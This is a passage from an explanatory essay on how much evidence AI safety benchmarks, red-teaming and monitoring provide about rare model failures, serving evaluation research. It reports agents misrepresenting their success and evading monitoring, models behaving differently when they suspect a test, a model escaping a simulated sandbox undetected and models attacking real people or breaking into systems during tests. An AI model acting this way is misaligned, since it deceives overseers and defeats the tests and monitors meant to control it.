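| 0.1% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Suppose a benchmark can have at most 100,000 independent prompts, and it is used to test whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no failures can't halve the odds in its favor. Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. If the alternative were instead a model that never fails, halving the odds would take about half as many prompts.

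Kaur also concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms. When the worrying rate is 1%, a clean run of AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favor the safer model, because a model with the worrying rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers, and one with the lower rate between two and three. When the worrying rate is 0.01%, a clean run still favors the safer model, but a single harmful answer favors the worrying rate and is much more informative. It would raise the regulator's belief in the worrying rate from 50% to 66%, while a clean run would lower it by less than one point.

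The same method can measure how much evidence a search that finds nothing provides, based on how often the search finds harm in a model that has the fault compared with one that doesn't. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single campaign that finds nothing then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure would if the worrying failure rate were 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against an acceptable model, finding nothing would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

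To measure the first of these rates, the tester needs a *positive control*, a model that is known to have the fault. Planted failures serve the same purpose, and in the earlier example the search found 15 of 20 planted regions. If the search never raises false alarms, a clean result divides the odds that a similar region exists by four, so a probability of 50% falls to 20%.

Ten clean runs would reduce the odds a millionfold if they were independent. But if the search always finds the same 15 regions and misses the same five, the repeats add nothing, and ten clean runs reduce the odds only fourfold, the same as one. Kaur defines an independent repeat as a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. A new seed alone may not be enough, as in the vehicle suspension problem.

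Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with this kind of gap. The company used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as severe. Finding all four known cases is a positive control, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, it shows only that the scan detects at least 47% of such cases, and even that assumes undiscovered cases are no harder to detect than the known ones.

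### When real use changes

Every bound so far applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution places no limit on harm under another, unless the tester assumes some link between them. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They therefore differ from ordinary use, but they could still resemble the prompts of real attackers. Kaur knew of no large public dataset of those.

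Even a good sample goes out of date. Suppose a share s of traffic after release is of a new kind, about which the tests provide no information. In the worst case all of it fails, so the bound becomes

(1 − s) · 3/n + s

With 3,000 clean tests and 1% new traffic, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Running more of the old tests cannot bring it below 1%. A change that only makes existing uses more common weakens the bound less. If no configuration becomes more than five times as common, the bound rises at most fivefold.

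The remedy is to keep sampling from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success and evaded monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. If the sessions were a random sample of current use, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of a behavior that never appeared in them would be 0.035%.

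### When a model suspects a test

A language model, unlike a runway detector, may be able to tell a test from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the AISI report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

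A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. In the worst case, though, it would never misbehave when it suspected a test, and it would rarely suspect one in real use. Of 3,000 tests that found no misbehavior, only the 120 (4%) in which the model didn't suspect a test would then count as evidence. The upper bound on the rate of misbehavior would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

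Evidence on the effect is mixed. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a test that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers only one environment.

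Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made behavior better or worse.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. Testers therefore can't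 assume that correcting for evaluation awareness would always raise the estimated failure probability.

A failure during a test is still evidence, even if the model says it thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

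A model's awareness that it is being tested is a particular problem for directed searches, because the most extreme configurations are often the least realistic. A prompt assembled to maximize harm may look more like a test than like something a customer would write. Audit tests drawn from recent real conversations are harder for the model to recognize.

Testers can also count failures in real use directly, but they then depend on a monitor to detect them. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 followed an instruction to escape, it got out without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which it refused, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most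 complicated steps. If a monitor missed 45% of failures in real use, n randomly sampled sessions without an alarm would limit the failure probability to about 5.4/n instead of 3/n.
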